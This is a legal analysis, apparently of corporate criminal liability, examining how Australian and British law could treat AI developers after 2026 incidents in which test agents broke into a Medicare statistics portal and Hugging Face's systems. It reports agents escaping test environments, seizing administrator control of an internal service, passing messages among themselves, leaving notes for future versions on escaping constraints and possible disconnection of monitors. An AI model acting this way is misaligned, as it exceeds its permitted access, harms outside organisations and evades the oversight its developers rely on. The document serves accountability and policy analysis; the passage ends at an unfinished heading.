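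The college had two protections against this. Its staff telephoned recruits to check that they were suitable and wanted to enrol, and before the debt arose it withdrew students who had shown no sign of studying. It dropped both protections in September 2015, although it knew the risks they guarded against, and its enrolments and revenue rose. The regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct, a civil wrong that by statute can consist of a system or pattern of behaviour, whether or not anyone identifies a particular victim. The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the appeals of the college and of a senior executive involved in the change.

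The case appears similar to that of a laboratory that runs an experimental model without its full safeguards, because in both a company removes a protection and continues the activity that the protection made safe. The decision supports Bant's general idea that a company's choices are visible in how it designs its processes, including the steps it removes.

The college case does not prove that a system can have a guilty mind. Unconscionability is a standard of conduct, and senior people at the college knew about the risks, so the court did not have to attribute knowledge to the college that no individual had. The college also profited directly from the bad enrolments. A laboratory gains almost nothing and could lose a good deal when its agent breaks into a statistics portal, so it is harder to treat the intrusion as the purpose of the design. Systems intentionality remains a theory in criminal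 cases. Inquiries into Australian casinos have used it, and the Law Commission of England and Wales left it out of its options for general reform but thought legislators might consider it for specific offences.

### What the theory would make of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is a very clear example of a system of conduct, because it repeats the same cycle of tasks, scores and adjustments thousands of times. Under Bant's theory, a laboratory could not easily deny that it intended what the pipeline is built to do, or that it knew the pipeline's main features. In the Medicare case, those features included live internet access, a model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and monitoring that missed the access for nearly two months.

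It is much harder to conclude that the laboratory intended the intrusion. Fee software applies the same settings to every account every month. A trained model given the same task twice may take different routes, most of them lawful. Entering the portal was one of a great many possible results, so the third step of the reasoning fails.

The fourth step is more promising for a prosecutor. A laboratory that trains agents to persist and gives them access to the live internet, with no effective way of noticing when they go too far, has left out the part of the system that would correct them. Bant could fairly call that recklessness. The laboratory's position would be worse if it found such intrusions in its logs and kept training without changing anything. Intrusions would then be a known and accepted feature of the pipeline, and a court that adopted the theory could reasonably find that the company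 knew what it was doing. By contrast, once OpenAI looked, it told the agency, though slowly, and cut off live internet access in these research environments.

### From a poor safety culture to recklessness

Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) examines a wider version of the problem, focusing mostly on agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime, often without those people realising. In the first of its three scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. What happened in Australia was similar, except that the user and the developer were the same company.

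Krook draws on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by machines whose makers cannot foresee what they will do. The argument that developers cannot be responsible for what they cannot predict is too generous to them. OpenAI could not have predicted this portal, but it could have predicted that agents would sometimes get around a barrier, just as a person who lets a dog run loose in a park can predict that it might bite someone without knowing whom. Krook proposes closing the gap by holding developers liable for public harm and systemic risks, through their corporate governance and through strict liability offences, which need no proof of fault.

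A poor safety culture does not by itself make a developer reckless under the existing Code, although arguing that it does is the nearest way to hold the developer liable for its governance. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and the Attorney-General's Department takes the Code to require that a particular employee, agent or officer realised the risk. A poor safety culture often means that nobody realised it.

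One laboratory might test its agents, find that three runs in a thousand get past a login page, and go ahead because a competitor is about to release something. Another might never have tested for this. Most people would say the second has the worse safety culture, but only the first has knowingly taken the risk. The law would ignore this difference if it automatically treated poor culture as recklessness. But if it never did so, a laboratory could protect itself by not looking. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act creates the same bad incentive for British companies to keep their senior managers from looking.

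A sensible middle position is that a company is reckless if it fails to look for a problem it already has reason to suspect, so the date of the conduct matters. In June 2026 a laboratory could say with some plausibility that it had not thought a data-retrieval agent might break into a government site. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed intrusions by their models. A developer that now gives an agent live internet access without monitoring it will find it hard to persuade a jury that nobody had thought of the risk.

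Even so, proving recklessness would not convict the company under section 478.1, which requires intention and knowledge.

### The missing negligence offence

The Code's computer offences all have the same problem. The five that punish access, modification or impairment are:

| Section | What the accused must cause | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477.1 | Unauthorised access, modification or impairment of communication | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends to commit or assist a serious offence by it | The same as for the serious offence |
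| 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data | Knows it is unauthorised, and is reckless about impairing data | 10 years |
| 477.3 | Unauthorised impairment of electronic communication | Knows it is unauthorised | 10 years |
| 478.1 | Unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it | Intends it and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 478.2 | Unauthorised impairment of data on a disk, card or similar device | Intends it and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |

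Two further offences, possessing and supplying data for use in a serious computer offence, also require intention. Recklessness appears only in section 477.2, where it concerns damage to data and is required in addition to knowledge, so carelessness alone is not enough for any of these offences.

This is unfortunate, because Part 2.5 fits trained models best when the fault is negligence. Section 12.4 does not require any individual to have been negligent, and it treats poor information systems as evidence of negligence. A log that records an intrusion in June and that nobody reads until August is a good example of such a system. But section 12.4 only explains how a company can be negligent. It does not create an offence, and no negligence offence covers this kind of harm. If the agent had caused a death, prosecutors could at least have considered manslaughter.

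If Parliament made it an offence to cause unauthorised access negligently, a jury might still acquit OpenAI. As the department stresses, a company can fail to exercise due diligence without falling far enough short of reasonable care to be criminally negligent. The prosecution could point to the reduced safeguards, the live connection and the weeks in which nobody noticed. Walsh's remedy of unplugging the computer is too simple for an agent that has to learn to research the web, but OpenAI later blocked live access, which suggests that it could have managed without that access earlier.

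The defence would reply that the task was harmless, the portal was badly secured and an intrusion on any single run was unlikely. It would also call witnesses from other laboratories to say that they trained agents in the same way. The test is what a reasonable company would do, so common practice would be relevant but not decisive. If several leading laboratories had to admit to break-ins within a few months, a jury might well think that the common practice fell short of reasonable care.

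## What would prove that an AI developer tolerated unsafe practice?

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor who blames an AI developer's culture for an offence must prove that the culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. Tolerance is the most likely accusation, because no sensible manager would tell staff to let AI agents break into other people's computers. On an ordinary reading, people tolerate a breach if they know it is happening or likely to happen and could stop it, but don't. Evidence of tolerance would also help a jury decide whether the company was negligent and help a judge decide how large a penalty it deserves.

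### Evidence from a laboratory's own records

Investigators usually work out a company's habits from its documents and staff interviews. At an AI laboratory, they might look for seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests a tolerated practice | Suggests a single error |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Managers override similar warnings again and again without giving reasons | One manager misjudges one warning |
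| Release deadlines | Tests get shorter whenever a launch is near | One team skips a test, and the company delays the launch when it finds out |
| Pay and promotion | People who delay a launch lose out | People who find problems do as well as people who launch products |
| Safety staffing | Managers know that reviewers cannot keep up, and give them more work | A sudden rush overwhelms a team that usually copes |
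| Incident logs | The same fault keeps appearing, and staff close each entry without fixing it | The fault appears once, and staff fix it |
| Disclosure | The company tells victims only when they are about to find out anyway | One notice goes out late |
| Published safety framework | Staff routinely skip a check that the company promised | One team skips the check, and an audit catches it |

Deadlines and bonuses prove little by themselves, because nearly every company has them. A company's failure to keep a promise in its published framework is stronger evidence, because the company set that standard itself, but a prosecutor would still have to show that managers knew about the failure.

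Staffing changes are easy to misread. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. That could weaken safety work or bring it closer to the people who build the models. A court would want to know whether reviewers could still stop a run after the change. The reorganisation cannot have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before it.

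Old complaints are similarly limited as evidence. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable future AI, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A court could treat this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had heard the complaint, but it is poor evidence of how different teams handled different models two years later.

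### What accidents in other industries show

Psychologists have used surveys to study workplace safety since 1980, when Dov Zohar asked workers in 20 Israeli factories how much their managers cared about it. These surveys measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how safety ranks against speed and output. Climate is easier to measure than culture, which also includes habits that people no longer notice.

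*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 203 samples covering 186,440 people. Across industries, the resource most consistently linked to safety was a supportive environment, a category that included safety climate. Another meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010), found that workers' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than other parts of safety climate. But it also found that injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. Part of the link may therefore arise because people who have seen colleagues get hurt trust their managers less.

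There is better evidence that managers' behaviour affects safety. In an experiment published in 2002, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The supervisors began to talk about it more often, and their groups had fewer minor injuries.

The correlations in this research are mostly weak to moderate, and even a real effect across many companies does not show what caused a particular accident. Suppose 100 companies have a poor safety climate and 100 have a good one. In one year, 30 of the companies with a poor climate have a serious accident, and so do 10 of those with a good climate. The correlation between poor climate and accidents is then 0.25. Even if climate caused the whole difference, about 10 of the 30 accidents would have happened anyway, and the figures cannot show which 10. A two-in-three chance that poor climate caused a given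 accident might be enough in a civil case, but it leaves plenty of reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The research also mostly concerns injuries to workers in ordinary jobs, so it is little help in predicting how often an AI agent will break into a website.

A prosecutor therefore has to trace a particular habit to a particular event. The sociologist Diane Vaughan did this for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan used NASA's records to show that engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it, one flight at a time, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly believed they were following the rules, which is why such a habit can last for years in an organisation full of careful people.

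Paperwork can hide unsafe practice. Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that codes of conduct, training and similar programmes reduced misconduct, and that companies might adopt them largely to look respectable and reduce their liability. A laboratory could do the same by publishing a framework and requiring a safety review before every run. A court could test whether the reviews were real by checking how often they stopped or changed a run. If reviewers approved 500 runs out of 500 without changes, the runs may all have been safe, but the laboratory would need to explain why the reviewers never found anything to change.

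### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left an unusually full public record of what a laboratory's staff had noticed beforehand. The agents that broke in were looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to see everything the models could do.

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

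- Late May: an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not.
- 27 June: after a security alert, responders trace unusual activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service. They take it offline, and begin blocking the agents' access.
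- 7 July: the tests resume.
- 8 July: agents get back onto the internet.
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: another alert inside OpenAI's own network leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face. It goes public the next day.

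The advice of 27 June is the best evidence of tolerance. Responders had worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to pass messages and move around the network, and someone judged that the test could go on. But it was a Saturday, and one on-call decision may be just a mistake. A prosecutor would want the records of every similar alert. If on-call staff usually let a run continue when agents broke their limits, OpenAI had a practice of accepting such breaches.

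The response on 5 and 6 July is evidence that the company did not tolerate breaches. Staff shut the service down, removed the agents' access and reported the software's weakness to the company that made it. But the tests resumed within two days, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not appreciate the agents' message-passing or its significance. Other people at the company had seen the message-passing in May and again in June.

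Air accident investigators sort causes like these using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes as a possible model for AI. It has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. The on-call advice would probably count as an unsafe act. Restarting the tests without understanding how the agents had cooperated looks more like unsafe supervision. If OpenAI had no reliable way to get the May observation to the leaders who needed it in July, that was an organisational failure.

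Only the organisational failure reveals much about culture, and under section 12.4 of the Australian Code it is better evidence of negligence than of tolerance. It would show tolerance only if managers knew that such warnings regularly got lost and did nothing about it.

When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during one run that helped produce the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI therefore could not plead ignorance if the same thing happened in a later run, though the finding does not show that anybody knew during the original run.

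OpenAI accepted in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and leaves out how OpenAI ran its own investigation.

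The speed of disclosure is also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal. A prosecutor could point out that Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion and called in the police, while Services Australia knew nothing. OpenAI could answer that the Medicare access was much less serious and that it was searching a huge number of old records at the time. Its later behaviour helps its case somewhat. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' conduct, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

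### What the states want to know

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues were harsher, writing to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". Unwillingness is close to tolerating unsafe practice, whereas inability is incompetence.

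The attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had not checked that its test environment was really isolated, and that it had ignored several warnings:

- An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.
- In earlier tests there had been cases in which monitoring systems "had been disconnected".
- OpenAI often ran several tests at once, and they produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

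All three allegations come from press reports, and the last relies on unnamed sources. The monitoring allegation would be the most damaging if staff had switched the systems off and managers had accepted it, but its wording doesn't make clear whether staff or agents switched them off. The workload allegation is the easiest to check. If managers knew that nobody could read the logs but kept adding tests, they at least accepted the risk of missing something.

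The states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could run them responsibly, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The Alabama Attorney General then went further in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), accusing the company of a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI's timeline contradicts that, since its monitoring raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. But the alarms could also hurt OpenAI, because a company that carries on after an alarm is easier to accuse of tolerating unsafe practice than one that never had an alarm.

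The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests, some of which go directly to culture. Besides the records of the July tests, the state demanded:

- the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and all documents about those concerns;
- documents on any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models;
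- every policy meant to keep model tests safe, along with any complaints that such policies were missing.

A complaint about a missing rule shows that someone saw the problem, and the reply shows what managers thought of it. Florida's criminal subpoena over the university shooting, by contrast, was mainly about how OpenAI handled threats by its users.

But the demand for names could do harm. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the demand covers any test at any time. An engineer who expects to be on a state prosecutor's list may mention a worry over lunch instead of writing it down. A list could also mislead, because a laboratory with 200 recorded complaints may have staff who feel free to complain. Knowing what happened after each complaint would be more useful. Investigators could ask for the complaints without the names and identify people later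 if they needed to interview them.

Alabama is looking for breaches of consumer protection law, not for a crime. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards, and Duball mentions reports of an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency.

How a company treats people who speak up may be the most telling evidence. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three reported having been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the break-in. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The dismissals were ordinary discipline if the three had passed on trade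 secrets that the evaluators did not need, but if they had passed on facts about the break-in that OpenAI wanted to keep from its reviewers, other staff would have learned that speaking candidly could get them dismissed. It would help to know what they shared and whether OpenAI has dismissed people for comparable leaks unrelated to safety.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

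An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models over seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 records before its first disclosure but missed some, and in August it found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

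The same kind of wrong setting exposed four models, and at least one case went unnoticed for about seven months, so this looks like more than a single error. It suggests that Anthropic had no reliable check on whether its partner's tests were really offline. A court might call this a negligent system, and perhaps a worse lapse in basic checking than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls on their internet access. But OpenAI's record is closer to tolerance, because some of its staff saw agents reaching the internet, while nothing in Anthropic's account shows that employees saw the connection and let it remain.

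Anthropic is open to a different criticism, because it had already reported milder versions of the same behaviour in its models. These included a willingness to do harm to finish a task, which it calls "recklessness" (a description of the model, not of the legal fault of staff). A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic should therefore have checked the connection with special care before running hacking tests without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

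In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' values. In September it withdrew that view, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It also admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that one of its new monitors would have missed the worst case. These admissions carry some weight because they are against the company's interest, but they still come from the company and are mostly about the models. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to examine the records and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. That gives METR a better chance of learning how decisions were made than it had in six days at OpenAI.

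In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Warnings look clearer once people know the outcome than they did at the time. A fair trial would therefore need evidence of the alerts that were not followed by harm as well as the one that was.

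### Written standards for a safety culture

When Canada rejected corporate culture as a test in 2002, it thought the idea too vague. For AI developers there is now something more definite. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. One of its measures commits developers of the most advanced models to promote a "healthy risk culture", and gives examples of what that looks like:

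- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks;
- the people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
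- the company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy, and does not retaliate against people who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

Several of these leave evidence that is harder to fake than a written policy, such as three years of anonymous surveys in which most staff say they feel safe objecting. A prosecutor outside Europe could also use the list as evidence of what the signatories accepted as good practice. The list would not settle a criminal case, since the indicators are only examples and a company could miss one or two without having tolerated any offence.

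California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets round human oversight, and to follow it. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Failing to follow the framework can therefore break the law in itself, without proof of anyone's state of mind about a particular intrusion.

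The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking but not an escape. The Medicare access almost certainly did not qualify.

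SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The Act does not list outside researchers among the protected recipients, so it would probably have done little for the three people OpenAI dismissed if they spoke only to METR and Redwood. It also gives less protection to engineers outside safety roles, although California's general whistleblower law may help them. Some companies in other industries go further and promise not to punish staff who report their own honest mistakes.

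Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, update the reporter monthly and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. British law gives senior people some reason to stay ignorant, and these requirements make that harder. If a warning about agents reaching the internet went through this channel and the tests continued unchanged for a year, a prosecutor would have dated evidence that directors had heard of the problem.

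A company can still limit its exposure by promising little. Published frameworks mostly cover dangers that companies have already listed, such as biological weapons and hacking, and commit almost no company to look for new ones. The agents that passed messages to each other through an internal service posed a danger of the kind these lists leave out. Companies have also weakened some commitments in later versions without explaining why. If courts hold developers to their own commitments, cautious lawyers will advise them to make fewer and vaguer ones unless regulators set a minimum.

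Outside ratings offer a partial check. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and companies' survey answers. That is a reasonable way to compare what companies promise, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed break-ins by their own models before August 2026.

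## Would an offence of failing to prevent harm work better?

To prove that a laboratory tolerated unsafe practice, prosecutors need a great deal of evidence about what its managers knew and accepted. They need much less of this evidence for a failure-to-prevent offence. They prove that someone connected with the company committed a particular wrong, and the company is then guilty unless it shows that it had proper measures to prevent that wrong. Britain introduced the first of these offences for bribery, Australia copied it in 2024, and in November 2026 the Australian government agreed to consider one for AI developers.

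### Bribery and fraud

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if an associated person, meaning anyone who performs services for it, pays a bribe to win business for it. The company can be liable even if its head office knew nothing about the bribe. It has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

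Companies worried about the word "adequate", since a procedure that failed to stop a bribe looks inadequate almost by definition. Parliament used "reasonable" instead when it created similar offences for the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in 2023. The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025 and applies only to large organisations. It covers fraud that an employee, agent or other associate commits to benefit the company or its clients. A large AI developer could already be liable if a sales manager lied to British customers about a model's safety tests.

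Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, in section 70.5A of the Criminal Code, took effect in September 2024. A company is liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The maximum fine is at least 100,000 penalty units, or A$33 million at the rate in force in June 2026. The maximum was about A$200,000 for unauthorised access to restricted data, the offence closest to what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare statistics portal.

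British prosecutors have used the bribery offence, though not often. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, pleaded guilty in 2015 over payments to win a hotel contract in Abu Dhabi. The oil services company Petrofac admitted seven counts in 2021 and had to pay about £77 million. In 2022 a British subsidiary of the commodity trader Glencore admitted two counts of failing to prevent bribery and five of bribery. Other companies have avoided trial by making deferred prosecution agreements.

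The first company to fight the charge before a jury was Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff. Its managing director had agreed to pay bribes for contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive found out, investigated and went to the police. The firm argued that a small business in one open-plan office needed little more than its general rules on honesty and its checks on payments. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then it had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

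The newer offences have less of a record. The first charge under the 2017 tax offence came only in 2025. Courts have had little chance to interpret the fraud offence because fraud investigations often take years. No prosecution under the Australian bribery offence seems to have become public.

### How it differs from blaming the culture

The third column of this table is the offence that Australia is considering for AI developers.

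| | Corporate culture (Part 2.5 of the Australian Code) | Failing to prevent bribery | Proposed AI offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen first | Someone commits the forbidden act | An associate commits bribery | A model "engages in harmful conduct" |
| The company's state of mind | Prosecutors prove it through the culture | Irrelevant | Not mentioned |
| Who proves whether the company took care | Prosecutors prove a bad or missing culture | The company proves adequate procedures | Undecided |
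| What a conviction means | The company intended, knew of or recklessly accepted the offence | The company did not do enough to stop someone else's offence | The developer did not do enough to stop its model |

Failure-to-prevent offences do not require proof of the company's state of mind, but the British and Australian ones still require proof of an individual's. Bribery requires intention or knowledge, so a prosecutor has to show that some associate had a guilty mind, though that person need not be a director or be charged.

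Requiring the company to prove that it took care helps prosecutors, who would otherwise have to work out from the outside how a large business supervises people. Jeremy Gans objects to reversing the burden because the state can demand documents and companies can lose records. His objection is weaker for an AI laboratory than for most companies, because the laboratory usually has extensive logs and its staff may be the only people who understand how a test worked.

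The strongest criticism is that these offences treat deliberate wrongdoing as mere omission. Elise Bant makes this objection because she argues that a company's systems reveal its intentions. If a company designs a sales scheme that only works through bribery, a conviction for failing to prevent bribery implies that someone else chose to bribe and the company only failed to stop them. Petrofac's convictions, for example, were all for failing to prevent bribery, although its former global head of sales had personally admitted 14 counts of bribery.

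Defenders reply that an offence prosecutors can prove is more useful than a more accurate one they never use. The record supports this. The British bribery offence has produced several convictions and settlements, whereas the Australian Law Reform Commission knew of only one case under the corporate-culture provisions by 2020, and the judge in that case directed an acquittal. Prosecutors can also bring both kinds of charge when the evidence allows, as they did against Glencore, but there is a risk that they will bring only the one that is easier to prove.

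Bant's objection is sometimes weaker for trained models than for bribery. If nobody at OpenAI wanted or expected an agent to enter the portal, "failed to prevent" is an accurate description. But it would greatly understate the fault of a laboratory whose staff knew that agents were guessing passwords on other people's websites and kept rewarding them for it. That laboratory would deserve a conviction based on intention or recklessness, which a failure-to-prevent offence cannot provide.

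### Recommendation 8

On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, released the 18 recommendations of the government's rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department, working with the federal police, Home Affairs and other agencies, should consider reforms to the criminal law. It names two options, and the government could adopt either or both:

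- criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance";
- a separate failure-to-prevent offence for a company that is responsible for developing an AI model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The prime minister's department (PM&C) makes a general case for tougher law in the review's executive summary. It argues that developers have market incentives to build more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

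Australia already had the broadest rule in the common-law world for finding fault in a company's practices, yet after its first serious incident with an AI agent it considered a new offence. Neither of the two options relies on corporate culture. This weakens the case for using the culture rule to deal with AI harm, but it doesn't prove the rule useless, because the Code has no computer offence of carelessness to which the rule could apply. A new offence could also work together with the existing approach. If Parliament made negligence part of the offence, section 12.4 would let a court assess the company's conduct as a whole.

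Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". That is an argument for removing knowledge from the offence, which the failure-to-prevent option would do. This change would not affect OpenAI, which will not face criminal penalties over the June incident, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped penalties because it had not technically broken the law, or whether the June access would have breached the new laws had they been in force.

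### When has a model done harm?

The Australian option differs from the British offences behind it in the conduct that must be prevented, and this matters more than the burden of proof. Bribery is a crime that the law already defines and a person commits, whereas "harmful conduct" by a model is not a defined crime and is not committed by a person.

In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales listed an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse among its options for reform. Copying the Bribery Act would not have worked, because prosecutors would have had to find a person who committed the hacking, and an AI agent acting on its own is not a person. The Australian wording avoids this problem by basing the offence on the model's conduct, but someone now has to decide which conduct counts.

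Parliament could define the harm in at least three ways. It could ask whether the model did something that would be an offence if a person had done it. That ties the new offence to familiar law, but it brings back the question of what the model knew, unless the definition leaves out the fault elements. Parliament could instead require damage of a certain kind or size, such as injury, loss of personal data or a service outage. Or it could list forbidden results, such as unauthorised access to a computer.

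The choice between a test based on damage and a list of forbidden results would decide a case like the Medicare one. In an email to Services Australia quoted by Information Age, OpenAI described an agent that read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Albanese called the privacy consequences minor. Under a test based on damage, OpenAI would probably not have been liable, even though an outsider's software had run instructions on the agency's server. A list of forbidden results that included unauthorised access would cover the case. It might also cover thousands of trivial events, such as an agent opening a page whose owner forgot to restrict access, so it would need some threshold of seriousness.

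The word "developing" raises a further difficulty. Customers may remove a model's safeguards after its release, or the developer may publish the model's weights for anyone to download and retrain. The company that trained the model is still, in one sense, responsible for developing it. A defence of reasonable steps could handle some of these cases, since no company can supervise copies that strangers run. But a developer that knew how easily others could remove the safeguards would have to explain why releasing the model was reasonable.

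### A regulator and a duty to report

The other option in Recommendation 8, penalties for egregious non-compliance, does not depend on harm at all. It needs rules to breach, and Australia does not have them yet. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, under legislation that the government plans for 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, the government is considering six duties for developers:

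- keep up security controls at every stage of development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- tell the government quickly about incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when the standards change along with the technology.

The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Control over market access gives the regulator leverage over foreign laboratories that a prosecutor might lack. The first of the six duties is also wide enough to cover training and testing inside a laboratory. The Medicare incident began there, so rules that covered only released products would have missed it.

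Under these duties, a regulator could act against a laboratory for having no monitoring, even if none of its agents had broken into anything. Criminal penalties for flagrant breaches would be easier to justify than a prosecution based on culture, because the company would have known the rule. They would also be much less likely to catch an honest mistake. But a company can only breach a duty that somebody thought to write down, so the rules will often miss dangers that nobody foresaw. This is the best reason for having the failure-to-prevent offence as well.

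Reporting is harder to fit with prosecution. Recommendation 3 is that the government should consider mandatory reporting to a deadline, including of misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing something its developers did not want). Recommendation 4 is that it should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example through protections like Australia's Limited Use rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber attack. Companies will write reports with their lawyers if every report can be used as evidence in court, but a complete ban on using reports might let a laboratory protect itself by confessing early. A workable compromise would protect the report but leave prosecutors free to demand the underlying logs.

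The review also recommended that the government and AI companies second and exchange staff, and that the government do more to encourage the companies to set up research in Australia, partly to gain influence over them. Close contact would help officials learn what good testing looks like, but it could also make them reluctant to prosecute a company that had recently set up research there.

### Florida and the US Senate

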